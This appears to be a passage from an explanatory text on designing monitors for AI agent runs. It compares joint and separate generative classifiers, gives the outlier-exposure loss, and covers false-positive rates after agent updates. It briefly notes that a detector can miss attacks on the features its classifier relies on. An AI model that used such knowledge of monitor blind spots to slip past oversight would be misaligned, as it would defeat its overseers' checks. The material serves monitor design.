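Two separate models may work as well as one joint model. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) compared joint models with pairs of separate ones on 29 datasets, at equal computing budgets. A joint model was often very close to the best pair but rarely better. It beat every pair only on small tables with a medium budget.

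Monitors built on separate models are less likely to make the same mistakes. But Li, Bradshaw and Sharma argue that a detector can miss an attack on the features its classifier relies on if the detector uses different features. They tried a compromise, in which a generative classifier models the internal features of a network trained to classify. Its accuracy on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 was about 90%, compared with under 50% for two of their fully generative classifiers, and it resisted attacks much better than the original network. An agent monitor could similarly model a judge's internal features instead of every token in a log file.

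### Teaching a classifier what unfamiliar runs look like

Outlier exposure gives a classifier some of a baseline's caution without a model of P(x). The builders add a large, varied collection of unrelated examples and train the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about them. With two classes, the extra loss on an outlier is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability that the run is bad. This is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and rises to 2.31 when p is 0.01, so the classifier learns not to pass unfamiliar runs with confidence. A score of 0.5 may not raise an alarm, though. The cost calculation for the imaginary company gave a threshold of 0.91 for a classifier trained on balanced data, so the operator would need a separate rule for uncertain cases.

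The outliers have to resemble the inputs the monitor will receive, which nobody knows in advance. For text, builders can use a large collection of web pages. In other fields, varied outliers are hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, gives the example of industrial machine recordings, where normal sounds are plentiful but defects are rare. Agent runs have the same problem. The paper recommends detectors that improve steadily as more outliers become available.

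*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection of new kinds of object on most image benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits are so different from the photographs in the other benchmarks. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in an unfamiliar style, because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to so many inputs. A monitor could have the same problem when a new version of an agent does honest work in a new way, so its builders would need to remeasure the false-positive rate after each update.
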